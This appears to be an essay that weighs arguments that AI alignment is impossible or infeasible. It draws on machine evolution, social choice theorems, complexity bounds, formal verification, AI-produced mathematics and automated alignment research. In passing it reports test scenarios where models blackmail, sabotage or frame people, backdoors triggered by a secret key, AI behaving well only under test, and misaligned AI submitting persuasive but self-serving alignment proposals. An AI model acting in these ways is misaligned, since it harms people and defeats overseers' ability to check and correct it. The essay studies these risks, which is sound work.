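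Evolution needs variation that passes from one generation to the next, and engineers can restrict this far more tightly than nature does. Suppose machines check every copy of their goals against a 256-bit fingerprint of the original. A random copying error would pass the check about once in 10^77 times, so even 10^50 faulty copies would almost certainly all be caught. Ellen replies that self-sufficient machines must keep learning, so much of the variation comes from new code rather than copying errors. The fingerprint check only detects changes to old code, so Ellen is right that it cannot show new code is safe. The machines would need some fixed part that judged new code well, and neither side has shown whether engineers could build one.

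Arithmetic gives the population premise some support. If each of a million machines had an independent one-in-a-million chance per century of turning against living things, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did so within a century. But a single rogue machine need not be a catastrophe if the others stop it. Critics add that restraint can be robust, citing India's Hindu majority, which has long refused to eat cattle it could easily slaughter. Ellen replies that a few thousand years is a short time for evolution, that people and cattle need much the same environment, and that some people in India slaughter cattle anyway.

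The human body is a better test, because it faces the problem that Landry and Ellen describe. It contains about 30 trillion cells, and selection favours any cell that divides faster than its neighbours. This leads to cancer, yet most bodies suppress it for decades. Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people and die of cancer less often, partly because they carry extra copies of a gene that helps to destroy damaged cells. A larger population therefore need not bring a greater risk if the defences improve too. But the defences do not work for ever, and cancer still kills millions of people a year. The comparison suggests that the danger would persist and that good design could reduce it, which is weaker than the claim that no design could prevent disaster.

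The difference in physical needs does not make conflict inevitable either. Factories already melt silicon without heating the towns around them. Machines could also expand into the rest of the solar system, where the lack of air and water would hinder them much less than us. Ellen replies that leaving the Earth takes a lot of resources, so selection would favour the machines that stayed. This is plausible, but those machines would destroy the biosphere only if nothing restrained them.

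So the argument depends on the premise about control, for which Ellen cites Ashby's law of requisite variety. In a simple version of the law, a regulator faces D disturbances and has R possible responses, and no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. There must then be at least D/R different outcomes. With a million disturbances and a thousand responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below a thousand.

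The law proves that control is incomplete, but not that any of the thousand remaining outcomes is deadly. Landry and Ellen would have to show that some uncontrolled effects both help machines to multiply and kill people, and that nothing could stop those effects in time. They describe how this might happen. Error correction removes the harmful variants it can detect, which leaves the undetectable ones to spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but resistant bacteria do not always spread unchecked, and doctors can develop new drugs against them.

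Engineers usually deal with imperfect safeguards by using several at once. If ten independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, all ten fail together only once in 10^20. Ellen objects that this works for aircraft, which operate in conditions that engineers understand, but not for machines that keep changing. This is a good objection, because a single change could defeat all ten safeguards, and they would no longer be independent. The estimate of one in 10^20 is therefore far too optimistic, but the true risk could still be low.

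The theory's definitions also limit what it could prove. *the convergent dynamic we missed* applies the argument to general AI built from standardised components, and says that an AI that moved to a body like ours would no longer count as artificial. An AI that depends on people for its chips and electricity also falls outside the theory. An aligned superintelligence could understand Landry's argument as well as Landry does and refuse to create a self-sufficient machine ecosystem. The claim that any use of AGI must end all life therefore goes well beyond the premises.

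Landry estimates that self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. This forecast of how fast selection would overcome control might be right. The premises support a strong tendency toward extinction if nobody counters it, but they do not make extinction logically necessary. Ellen has said that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

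### Is there a consistent target to align an AI with?

The remaining argument is that nobody can align an AI with human values, because an aligned AI needs a consistent target and human values do not provide one.

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) sets out the mathematical case. Part of it comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Suppose that three people rank three policies:

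- Ana prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Cara prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so an AI that tried to follow them would have no best policy to choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that always turns individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking has at least one of three faults: it sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, it lets a third option affect how the group ranks the other two, or it lets one person dictate the group's ranking.

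The rest of the case comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. Suppose a world has a billion people who each have a welfare of 100. Adding a billion people with a welfare of 40, whose lives are well worth living, doesn't seem to make the world worse if nobody else is affected. Sharing welfare equally and raising the total slightly, so that all 2 billion people have 75, then seems to be an improvement. But if we repeat these two steps often enough, we reach a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and we have to say this world is no worse than the first. Most people find that conclusion repugnant. An AI that ranked all possible worlds consistently would have to reject at least one of these intuitions.

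Eckersley concludes that an AI which makes high-stakes decisions should leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or spread its confidence over several rankings, instead of having a single exact objective. He does not conclude that alignment is impossible. He proves that, for an AI designed this way, the impossibility theorems become lower bounds on how uncertain it must be. Such an AI could leave a disputed choice to people.

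The sceptic can reply that a powerful AI would still face disputed choices, and that even doing nothing would go against somebody's wishes. The same is true of every government. Alignment is impossible if it means satisfying everyone completely, for reasons that have little to do with AI, but the theorems don't rule it out if it means keeping people alive. If a majority ranks extinction below every other option, extinction loses every head-to-head vote, so it cannot be part of a circle like the one above.

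Even with a clear target, an AI may be unable to help one person without helping that person's enemy. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) starts from an exchange with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic chatbot. The chatbot refused to help a user plan how to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed the strategies when the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch out for.

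They model this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

1. Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice enables the defender to work out her best strategy.
2. Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice does not enable the attacker to work out his.
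3. No situational awareness: the AI cannot tell the two apart, so both get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. In a large game, the hard part is finding which of the many available moves the best strategies use. The defender's best strategy reveals this, so the attacker only has to solve a set of linear equations to learn how often to make each of his own moves. He can therefore use any advice that gives the defender her best strategy to work out his own.

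If we drop any one of the conditions, the other two can hold together. The AI can tell only the defender, which helps her fully and gives the attacker nothing. It can publish the best strategy and accept that the attacker will use it. Or it can say nothing, which avoids harm but helps nobody. All this assumes that the attacker could not solve every game without advice, which depends on an unproved conjecture in computer science.

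A second model is about information instead of computing power. A treasure worth 1 is in one of two places, with equal probability, and each player searches one place. A player who finds the treasure alone gets all of it. Otherwise, each player gets 1/2. Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it, while the attacker has to guess. She gets 1 when the attacker guesses wrong and 1/2 when the attacker guesses right, for an average of 3/4. If the AI tells both players, both find the treasure and each gets 1/2, the same average as without advice.

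Public advice is sometimes useful, though. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game with four equally likely situations. The result depends only on the defender's move in two of them, and only on the attacker's move in the other two. If the AI always announces the situation, each player wins half the time. If it announces only the two situations in which the defender's move matters, she wins both of those and half the time in the others, so her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This helps the defender and not the attacker, even though the AI doesn't know which player is which.

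The theorem therefore rules out perfect help in every game, but it doesn't rule out all help that favours the defender. It also doesn't bear on whether people can give an AI the right goals, since an AI that wanted to help only defenders would face the same conflict. Companies can weaken the conflict by vetting users, and some already restrict their newest models to approved organisations. Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker may pose as a defender, even over many conversations, if the advice is worth the trouble. How much vetting helps depends on what the AI can check and how hard it is to pose as a defender.

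## Could alignment be possible but take too much computation?

A sceptic can accept that some method would align an AI and still argue that no computer could finish running it. The arguments for this version of the infeasibility claim come from complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

Computer scientists usually count a method as practical if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A method that takes n³ steps on an input of size n does eight times as much work when the input doubles. An exponential method that takes 2^n steps does twice as much work each time n grows by one. At n = 100, the first method takes a million steps and the second takes more than 10^30.

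Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". One example is whether a logical formula containing a hundred statements can be made true by some choice of which statements are true and which are false. Checking a given choice takes moments, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one that works for every formula that has one. coNP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Whether an AI is harmless on every input is typically in coNP, because a single harmful input proves that it isn't. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP, along with questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length.

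A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. "Hard" and "complete" are defined in the same way for coNP and PSPACE. Showing that a problem is hard or complete for one of these classes does not prove that it takes exponential time. If P equals NP, every problem in NP and coNP has a polynomial-time algorithm, although PSPACE-hard problems might still lack one. Most theorists expect P and NP to differ, but nobody has proved it.

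### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to work out how much computation is needed to achieve alignment, not just to check it. The paper models alignment as a conversation. A task has D_s possible states (D_s is unrelated to the difficulty D), and an objective gives each state a score between 0 and 1. Each agent, human or AI, has some private knowledge about the true state and a prior, the probabilities it starts from. The agents take turns announcing the score they expect. Each announcement lets the others rule out states in which the speaker would have announced something else. The conversation succeeds when the agents' expectations differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

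This standard is far weaker than certainty. It also concerns only what the agents believe, so an AI could agree with a person about the value of a plan, then do something else, and still meet the standard. Nayebi assumes the agents are honest.

With M tasks and N agents who can compute anything instantly, Nayebi proves that the number of messages needed is at most of order MN²D_s + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). For one task and two agents, this is of order

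D_s + 1/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the number of messages needed to arrive at a common prior, and the second is the number needed to agree once the agents have one. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the state, there are 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Sending that many messages at a billion a second would take 4 × 10^13 years, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. The second term is only 10,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1.

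If the agents share a prior from the start, the first term disappears, and the number of messages no longer depends on the number of states. For two such agents, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives a bound of order 1/(δε²) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. At ε = δ = 0.1, this is 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor.

The 40 trillion years come from an upper bound, so the conversation need not take longer than that and might take less. Supporting the infeasibility claim requires lower bounds, and Nayebi proves four. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are, and every bound leaves out a constant factor.

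| Conversations the bound covers | Least cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All of them | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Those in which the agents' beliefs end no further apart than they began | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Those in which each bit shifts the odds by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first build a common prior in a prescribed way | MN²(D_s ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Those in which agents with limited computing power learn about each other by drawing samples | 1/ν samples before the first message |

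Only the first bound covers every possible method, and it doesn't depend on the number of states. For one task, two agents and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 13 bits. For a million tasks and a thousand agents, it comes to about 3 × 10^12 bits, or 400 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The number of bits actually needed could be much higher, but this theorem doesn't show that it is. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of tasks or agents is astronomical, for instance if each of the 2^100 states needs its own objective. Nayebi has this kind of case in mind when concluding that nobody can feasibly encode "all human values". That conclusion therefore depends on how many separate objectives human values amount to, which the theorem doesn't establish.

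The third bound again depends on the number of states. With 100 facts and ν = 0.1, two agents would have to exchange about 5 × 10^29 bits. But this bound applies to one family of conversations, and only for some choices of objective, priors and starting knowledge.

The fourth bound can be even larger. If the priors differ by only e^(−D_s), a task with just 100 states, not 100 facts, requires about 10^43 samples. Nayebi compares this to finding a needle in a haystack, because the agents disagree about something so rare that sampling almost never turns it up. But on its own, a difference in priors that small changes the expected score by less than 10^−43, so resolving the disagreement would have almost no effect on the average. Rare hazards matter more when their probability is small but not negligible. To see an event with a probability of one in a million, an agent needs about a million samples,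 which is a lot of work if a person has to judge each one but well within reach of a computer.

Nayebi's most striking figure is also for agents with limited computing power. Two of them share a prior, ε and δ are both a generous 1/2, and an observer must find it hard to tell their conversation from one between perfect reasoners. The procedure is then guaranteed to finish within about 10^(10^13) basic operations, vastly more than the number of atoms in the universe. This is again an upper bound for one procedure, and a better one might be much faster. Still, a conversation with few messages can involve an enormous amount of computation for each message.

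Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard even for honest and perfectly rational agents, it must be at least as hard for real ones. This is right about the agents, but the model combines the best case for agents with the worst case for tasks. The lower bounds prove that some objectives and priors are hard to agree on, and ours may not be among them.

Nayebi's own conclusion is that alignment is "tractable in principle", provided that people limit what they ask for and make use of the structure of the task. The suggestions include:

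- agreeing on a small set of values, such as those that keep an AI willing to accept correction;
- delegating some objectives, or revealing them gradually, instead of specifying everything at once;
- concentrating on the states in which mistakes would be dangerous;
- agreeing on the best action or on a particular risk, instead of the full expected score.

Agents may need far fewer messages to agree if their values have structure. Suppose the 100 facts fall into ten groups of ten, and the value of an outcome is the average of ten scores, each depending on a different group. The agents can then treat the groups as ten tasks with 1,024 states each. If they agree on every score to within 0.1, they also agree on the average to within 0.1. Nayebi's formula with M = 10 and N = 2 gives about 1.3 billion messages, which take just over a second at a billion messages a second. Human values probably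 don't divide so neatly. For example, whether a sedative helps or kills a patient can depend on which other drugs the patient takes. Still, the calculation shows that the 40 trillion years come from treating every combination of facts as a separate case.

### The cost of checking a finite system

People could agree on what an AI should do and still not know whether a given AI will do it. If the AI runs on a computer with finite memory, someone could in principle check by exhaustive search, so the question is decidable and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, points out that this applies to deployed language models, because they have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision.

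Proofs that checking is hard usually encode a logical formula in the system being checked. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) does this with a network that takes a single number as its input. In base 4, the number has one digit for each statement in the formula, which is 1 if the statement is true and 3 if it is false. The network's output is a sum with one term for each part of the formula. Each term is zero when its part holds, so the output is exactly zero when the whole formula is true. Anyone who could quickly tell whether such a network ever outputs zero could also quickly tell whether any combination of true and false statements makes the formula true, so the checking problem is NP-hard.

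*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies the same idea to safety. Yao constructs an AI that reads a combination of truth values and does harm exactly when those values make a given formula false. The AI is safe only if the formula is true for every combination, and deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete. The theorem assumes that the AI is flexible enough to represent any such rule, and that "safe" means harmless on every input.

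Yao extends the result to systems that may fail on a small fraction of inputs, ε, but only if ε is below the smallest failure rate that an imperfect system could have. For an AI that reads 100 truth values, that rate is one in 2^100, or about 10^−30, so the extension barely relaxes the demand for perfection. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion. Even at that rate, an AI making 1,000 decisions a second would fail every 11.6 days on average, which would be intolerable if each failure were a catastrophe. But one in a billion is still about 10^21 times too high for the theorem to apply to the AI that reads 100 truth values. As with the 3,000 tests in the previous section, 3 billion random tests without a failure would let engineers be 95 per cent confident that an AI meets the one-in-a-billion standard in cases of the same kind, and the weaknesses of such testing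 concern evidence rather than computation.

Agarwal asks for a checker that never approves a misaligned system, never rejects an aligned one and always finishes in polynomial time. If P differs from NP, no checker can do all three for every feed-forward network, a type in which information passes through the layers once. Checkers exist for each pair of requirements:

- Reluplex and Marabou always give the right answer about certain simple properties, but may take exponential time.
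- α-β-CROWN is fast and never approves a network wrongly, but its certificates cover only a limited range of inputs.
- A checker that approves everything is fast and never rejects an aligned system, but is useless.

Agarwal argues that a second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, because a fast checker can test only finitely many inputs. The paper's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1, answers 1 if the number exceeds a threshold, and counts as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers except between those two values, so tests elsewhere cannot distinguish them. However, a single test at 0.05 can, and anyone who can read the code can look up the threshold. The argument works against a checker that only observes answers, but not against one that can prove properties of the classifier from its code, as programmers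 do for sorting routines.

Self-modifying systems may be harder to check. Gumbau Mezquita considers an agent that rewrites its own code in one fixed, finite environment. If the specification can describe the results of repeated rewriting in a logical language that can express any problem in PSPACE, deciding whether the agent meets it is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita adds that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications allow no method faster than exponential. This claim is too strong, because the assumption rules out only polynomial methods, and some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that not every specification is intractable.

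One result does not depend on these unproved assumptions. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), verifying even simple properties of an idealised kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems, so this one would remain intractable even if P equalled NP. Like the others, this result concerns the hardest cases.

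### From the worst case to practice

A worst-case theorem rules out a method that is fast on every instance of a problem, but many of the instances people care about may still be easy. Chip designers routinely use programs that solve logical formulas with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete. The same programs can fail on a formula with a few hundred variables if someone designs it to be difficult.

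Gumbau Mezquita uses chess to show that a finite problem can be out of reach. The game has about 10^44 positions, and no computer could examine them all. But chess programs beat every human player, and computers have solved every position with seven pieces or fewer. Nobody needs perfect play to win at chess, so the example also shows how much people can achieve without an exact solution. An approximate solution is less likely to be enough for an AI whose first serious mistake would be fatal.

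Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider for advanced AI, because a capable system searches for edge cases instead of meeting situations at random, it may behave well only during tests, and one failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to worry about the worst inputs to a system, but the difficulty in the theorem comes from the worst systems that a checker could be given. Engineers can require an AI to be safe on every input and still choose a design for which this is easy to prove.

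The two worst cases occur together when someone builds a system to resist inspection. Yao describes an AI with a cryptographic backdoor that makes it do harm only when it receives a secret key. Finding the backdoor by examining the AI would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. A malicious developer might build such a system, or a misaligned AI might do so when designing its successor. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

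As with undecidability, a theorem showing that checking systems is hard does not show that building a safe one is hard. Solving large Sudoku grids is NP-complete, but a person who fills in a grid and then erases some of the numbers knows a solution without any search. Similarly, engineers who build a system and its safety proof together don't have to discover the proof afterwards. Today's training methods produce no such proof, so the sceptic can fairly ask whether a system built this way could compete with a trained network, which the hardness theorems don't settle.

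Conjectures about hardness can also turn out to be false. Computer scientists had long assumed that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes roughly n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes roughly n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams writes in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The improvements are tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for the first problem reduces the work on a list of a billion numbers by less than 2 per cent. Both problems already had polynomial-time methods, so the result is no evidence that NP-hard problems have them too. It does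 show that a faster method can exist even when researchers have long failed to find one.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The strongest recent evidence that useful cases can be manageable comes from ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A computer can check every step of the proofs. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

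Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines of machine-written proof in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the effort behind two earlier landmarks, which people verified by hand. The operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and the compiler CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. At those rates, 180 million lines would have taken 13,000 to 18,000 person-years. The comparison is rough, because a machine may need many more lines than a person to prove the same thing, but it shows how quickly AI can change the amount of proof that is practical to write.

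The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 small test programs, which feed data into the libraries. Each proof shows that, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Even so, each proof covers more inputs than anyone could test, a number with more than 150 million digits. This is possible because programmers write code with a regular structure that a proof can follow.

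An AI system is harder to verify, both because developers don't design trained networks to be easy to check and because the specification is harder to write. "The program never crashes" has an exact meaning, and a computer can recognise a violation, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harm or of what people want. Engineers might prove that a household robot's arm never exceeds a certain speed. To prove that the robot never hurts anyone, they would also need a model of the home and the people in it, and a definition of "hurt" that covered giving a child the wrong medicine as well as hitting someone.

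Developers currently fill this gap with examples of human preferences, models trained to predict those preferences, and written principles. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that these move the problem into the specification. If the specification is wrong, a perfect proof that the AI meets it guarantees only that the AI will reliably do the wrong thing, and a faster computer will not correct the mistake.

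## Could alignment be beyond human researchers, and would AI researchers change that?

According to the other version of the infeasibility claim, a workable design for alignment may exist, and may even be short, but no human researcher would ever find it. People would be like a dog faced with proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof takes a few lines and almost no computing power, but a dog cannot think of it, and a million dogs would do no better. The complexity theorems do not bear on this claim, because they concern how many steps a computer must take, not whether a person could think of the design.

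### Reasons to expect people to fail

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that inventing time travel, teleportation or antigravity would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, and Hamming did not count them as important problems, because nobody had an attack, meaning a way to begin that might lead to a solution. A bigger budget would not have helped, since a physicist with a grant for teleportation would not know which experiment to do first.

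Some alignment researchers see their own problem this way. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has said that the institute sees no promising approach to the core problem.

One difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what the problem is, as Yampolskiy's several dozen definitions show. MIRI once hoped to fix this. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that between about 2012 and 2014, MIRI staff often described alignment as more a mathematics problem than a programming one, and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. The commenter adds that MIRI later mostly gave up on finishing this work in time.

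Researchers also have no reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although tests exist for common failures such as deception and flattery. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". A solution has to work in those situations, but nobody can safely create them to test it.

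All these difficulties reflect what people understand now, and that can change. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given logical statement is valid, before anyone had exactly defined a mechanical procedure. Eight years later Turing gave a definition and used it to prove that no such procedure exists.

Alignment also differs from teleportation because researchers have working systems to experiment on. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", but is still very worried about future ones. Researchers therefore have some attack on the problem in today's systems, but they don't know whether it will still work on systems more capable than themselves.

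### Mathematics in 2026

When people were the only researchers, nobody could solve a problem that people could not, but this is no longer true in mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 including the failures, no more than a mathematician's pay for a month or two.

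One result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The zeros of a certain function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on its centre line. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges, but OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of the strip. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

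djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis six weeks later, on 20 November, using internal Claude models. djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in any one year was four.

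On the scale from the first section, long human failure on a problem shows that D is larger than the effort people have made so far. It is only weak evidence that D exceeds R_max once R_max includes the work of AI systems. In 2025, for example, the best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 166 years. A sceptic who concluded that a proof was humanly infeasible might have been right about people working without AI, but would have been wrong to infer that no proof would appear, because one did within a year.

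AI may not solve every problem that has defeated people. OpenAI's model produced results on only about 9 per cent of the problems it received, and a person and an AI worked together on Alpöge's proof.

How the models succeeded also matters. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, found his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the Riemann zeros presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In these cases, people already had many of the ideas they needed but had not found how to combine them. If the same is true of alignment, AI researchers could help a great deal. These examples are weaker evidence that AI could supply a concept that nobody has yet, although Sauer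 called the solutions "deeply creative".

AI researchers might also prove the sceptics right. In another of OpenAI's papers, the model proved that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. If there is a similar theorem about alignment, an AI may be the first to find it.

### What mathematics has and alignment lacks

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read it all. Reading it would take a person about 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day.

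People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof. OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeros is 199 pages long, while the formal statement of its result takes nine lines and relies on a standard definition of the function. Four days after OpenAI's release, 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean certificates, but Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems. Where there is no certificate, mathematicians have to read the proof. Henry Wilton, also in Proofs and Prompts, expected going through all the proofs to take months.

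Alignment has no equivalent of the nine lines, because nobody has an exact definition of what people want. AI could help to write one, but people would then have to judge whether it was right, which Lean cannot check. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures are as well as solve problems, and in alignment the equivalent task may be most of the work.

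An AI's mistakes in judging its own work would also matter more in alignment than in mathematics. A model that overrates its own proof does little harm, because Lean will reject the proof if it is wrong, but alignment research might have few checks besides the model's own judgement.

### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Alignment researchers can at least run experiments, and some results have been encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They placed it in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

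They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with a larger set of 85 million tokens (fragments of words) it fell to about 1 per cent.

They then tried examples in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of temptations. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate automated audit, whereas training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits.

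The experiment shows that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but also that a good test score can be misleading. A developer who saw only the first test would have rated the two training sets as equally good. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

The effect of alignment training is also harder to predict because it can depend on what a model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents that discussed different sets of intended values, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour as alignment training. The models could end up with different values.

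Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, is more pessimistic overall than Kutasov and colleagues. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that carry over well after trying others that did not, and they measured success on fictional dilemmas and audits, not on Carlsmith's dangerous inputs.

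This evidence counts against the comparison with teleportation. Researchers tried several approaches, found that one needed 28 times less data than another, and partly understood why. The evidence does not show that the same approach would work on a superintelligence.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI already does some of this work. In the experiment with advice, Claude drafted the dilemmas, wrote the answers and then revised them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

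In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) handed much more of the process to AI. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, one at a time, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safeguards. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked its scores on public safety tests and tried again. It also had to keep the model's general abilities largely intact.

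For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas. The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

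Eight hours is a short time for research, so the result does not show that the agents could outdo a human team working for a year. The larger limitation is that Chen and colleagues picked failures that public tests can measure and left out tasks that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing a system more capable than its overseers or getting a model to reveal what it knows. The claim that alignment is infeasible for humans is most plausible for these tasks.

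The checks on new tests and larger models make it less likely that the agents merely learned to raise their scores, and Kutasov and colleagues' first remedy shows why such checks are necessary. But a model 4.7 times larger is still far from a superintelligence.

### Can people trust the answer?

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research central to solving alignment. The main objection is that relying on it is circular. People want AI to solve alignment because they don't know how to build an AI they can trust, but they need to trust the AI that gives them the solution. A misaligned AI could propose a design that looked right but served its own goals.

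The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Mathematicians did not have to know whether Claude was honest to accept its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a sound checker rejects false proofs even from a dishonest prover. People could likewise accept an alignment proposal from an AI they distrusted, provided they could check the proposal well enough.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how good the checking would have to be. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred would work, and that reviewers accept 90 per cent of the ones that would work.

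| Faulty proposals that reviewers accept | Accepted proposals that would work |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 15 per cent |
| one in 10,000 | 99 per cent |

Most of the proposals accepted by reviewers who catch 95 per cent of faulty ones would still fail. If an AI learns to write proposals that persuade these reviewers, their results move towards the top row. A proof checker belongs in the bottom row. If AI produced a thousand times as many proposals, the second column would not change, so extra AI labour is of little use here unless the checking improves too.

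This could go wrong even if the AI is honest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgement lets errors through. A subtle mistake by an honest AI could lead its developers to confidently deploy an unsafe system.

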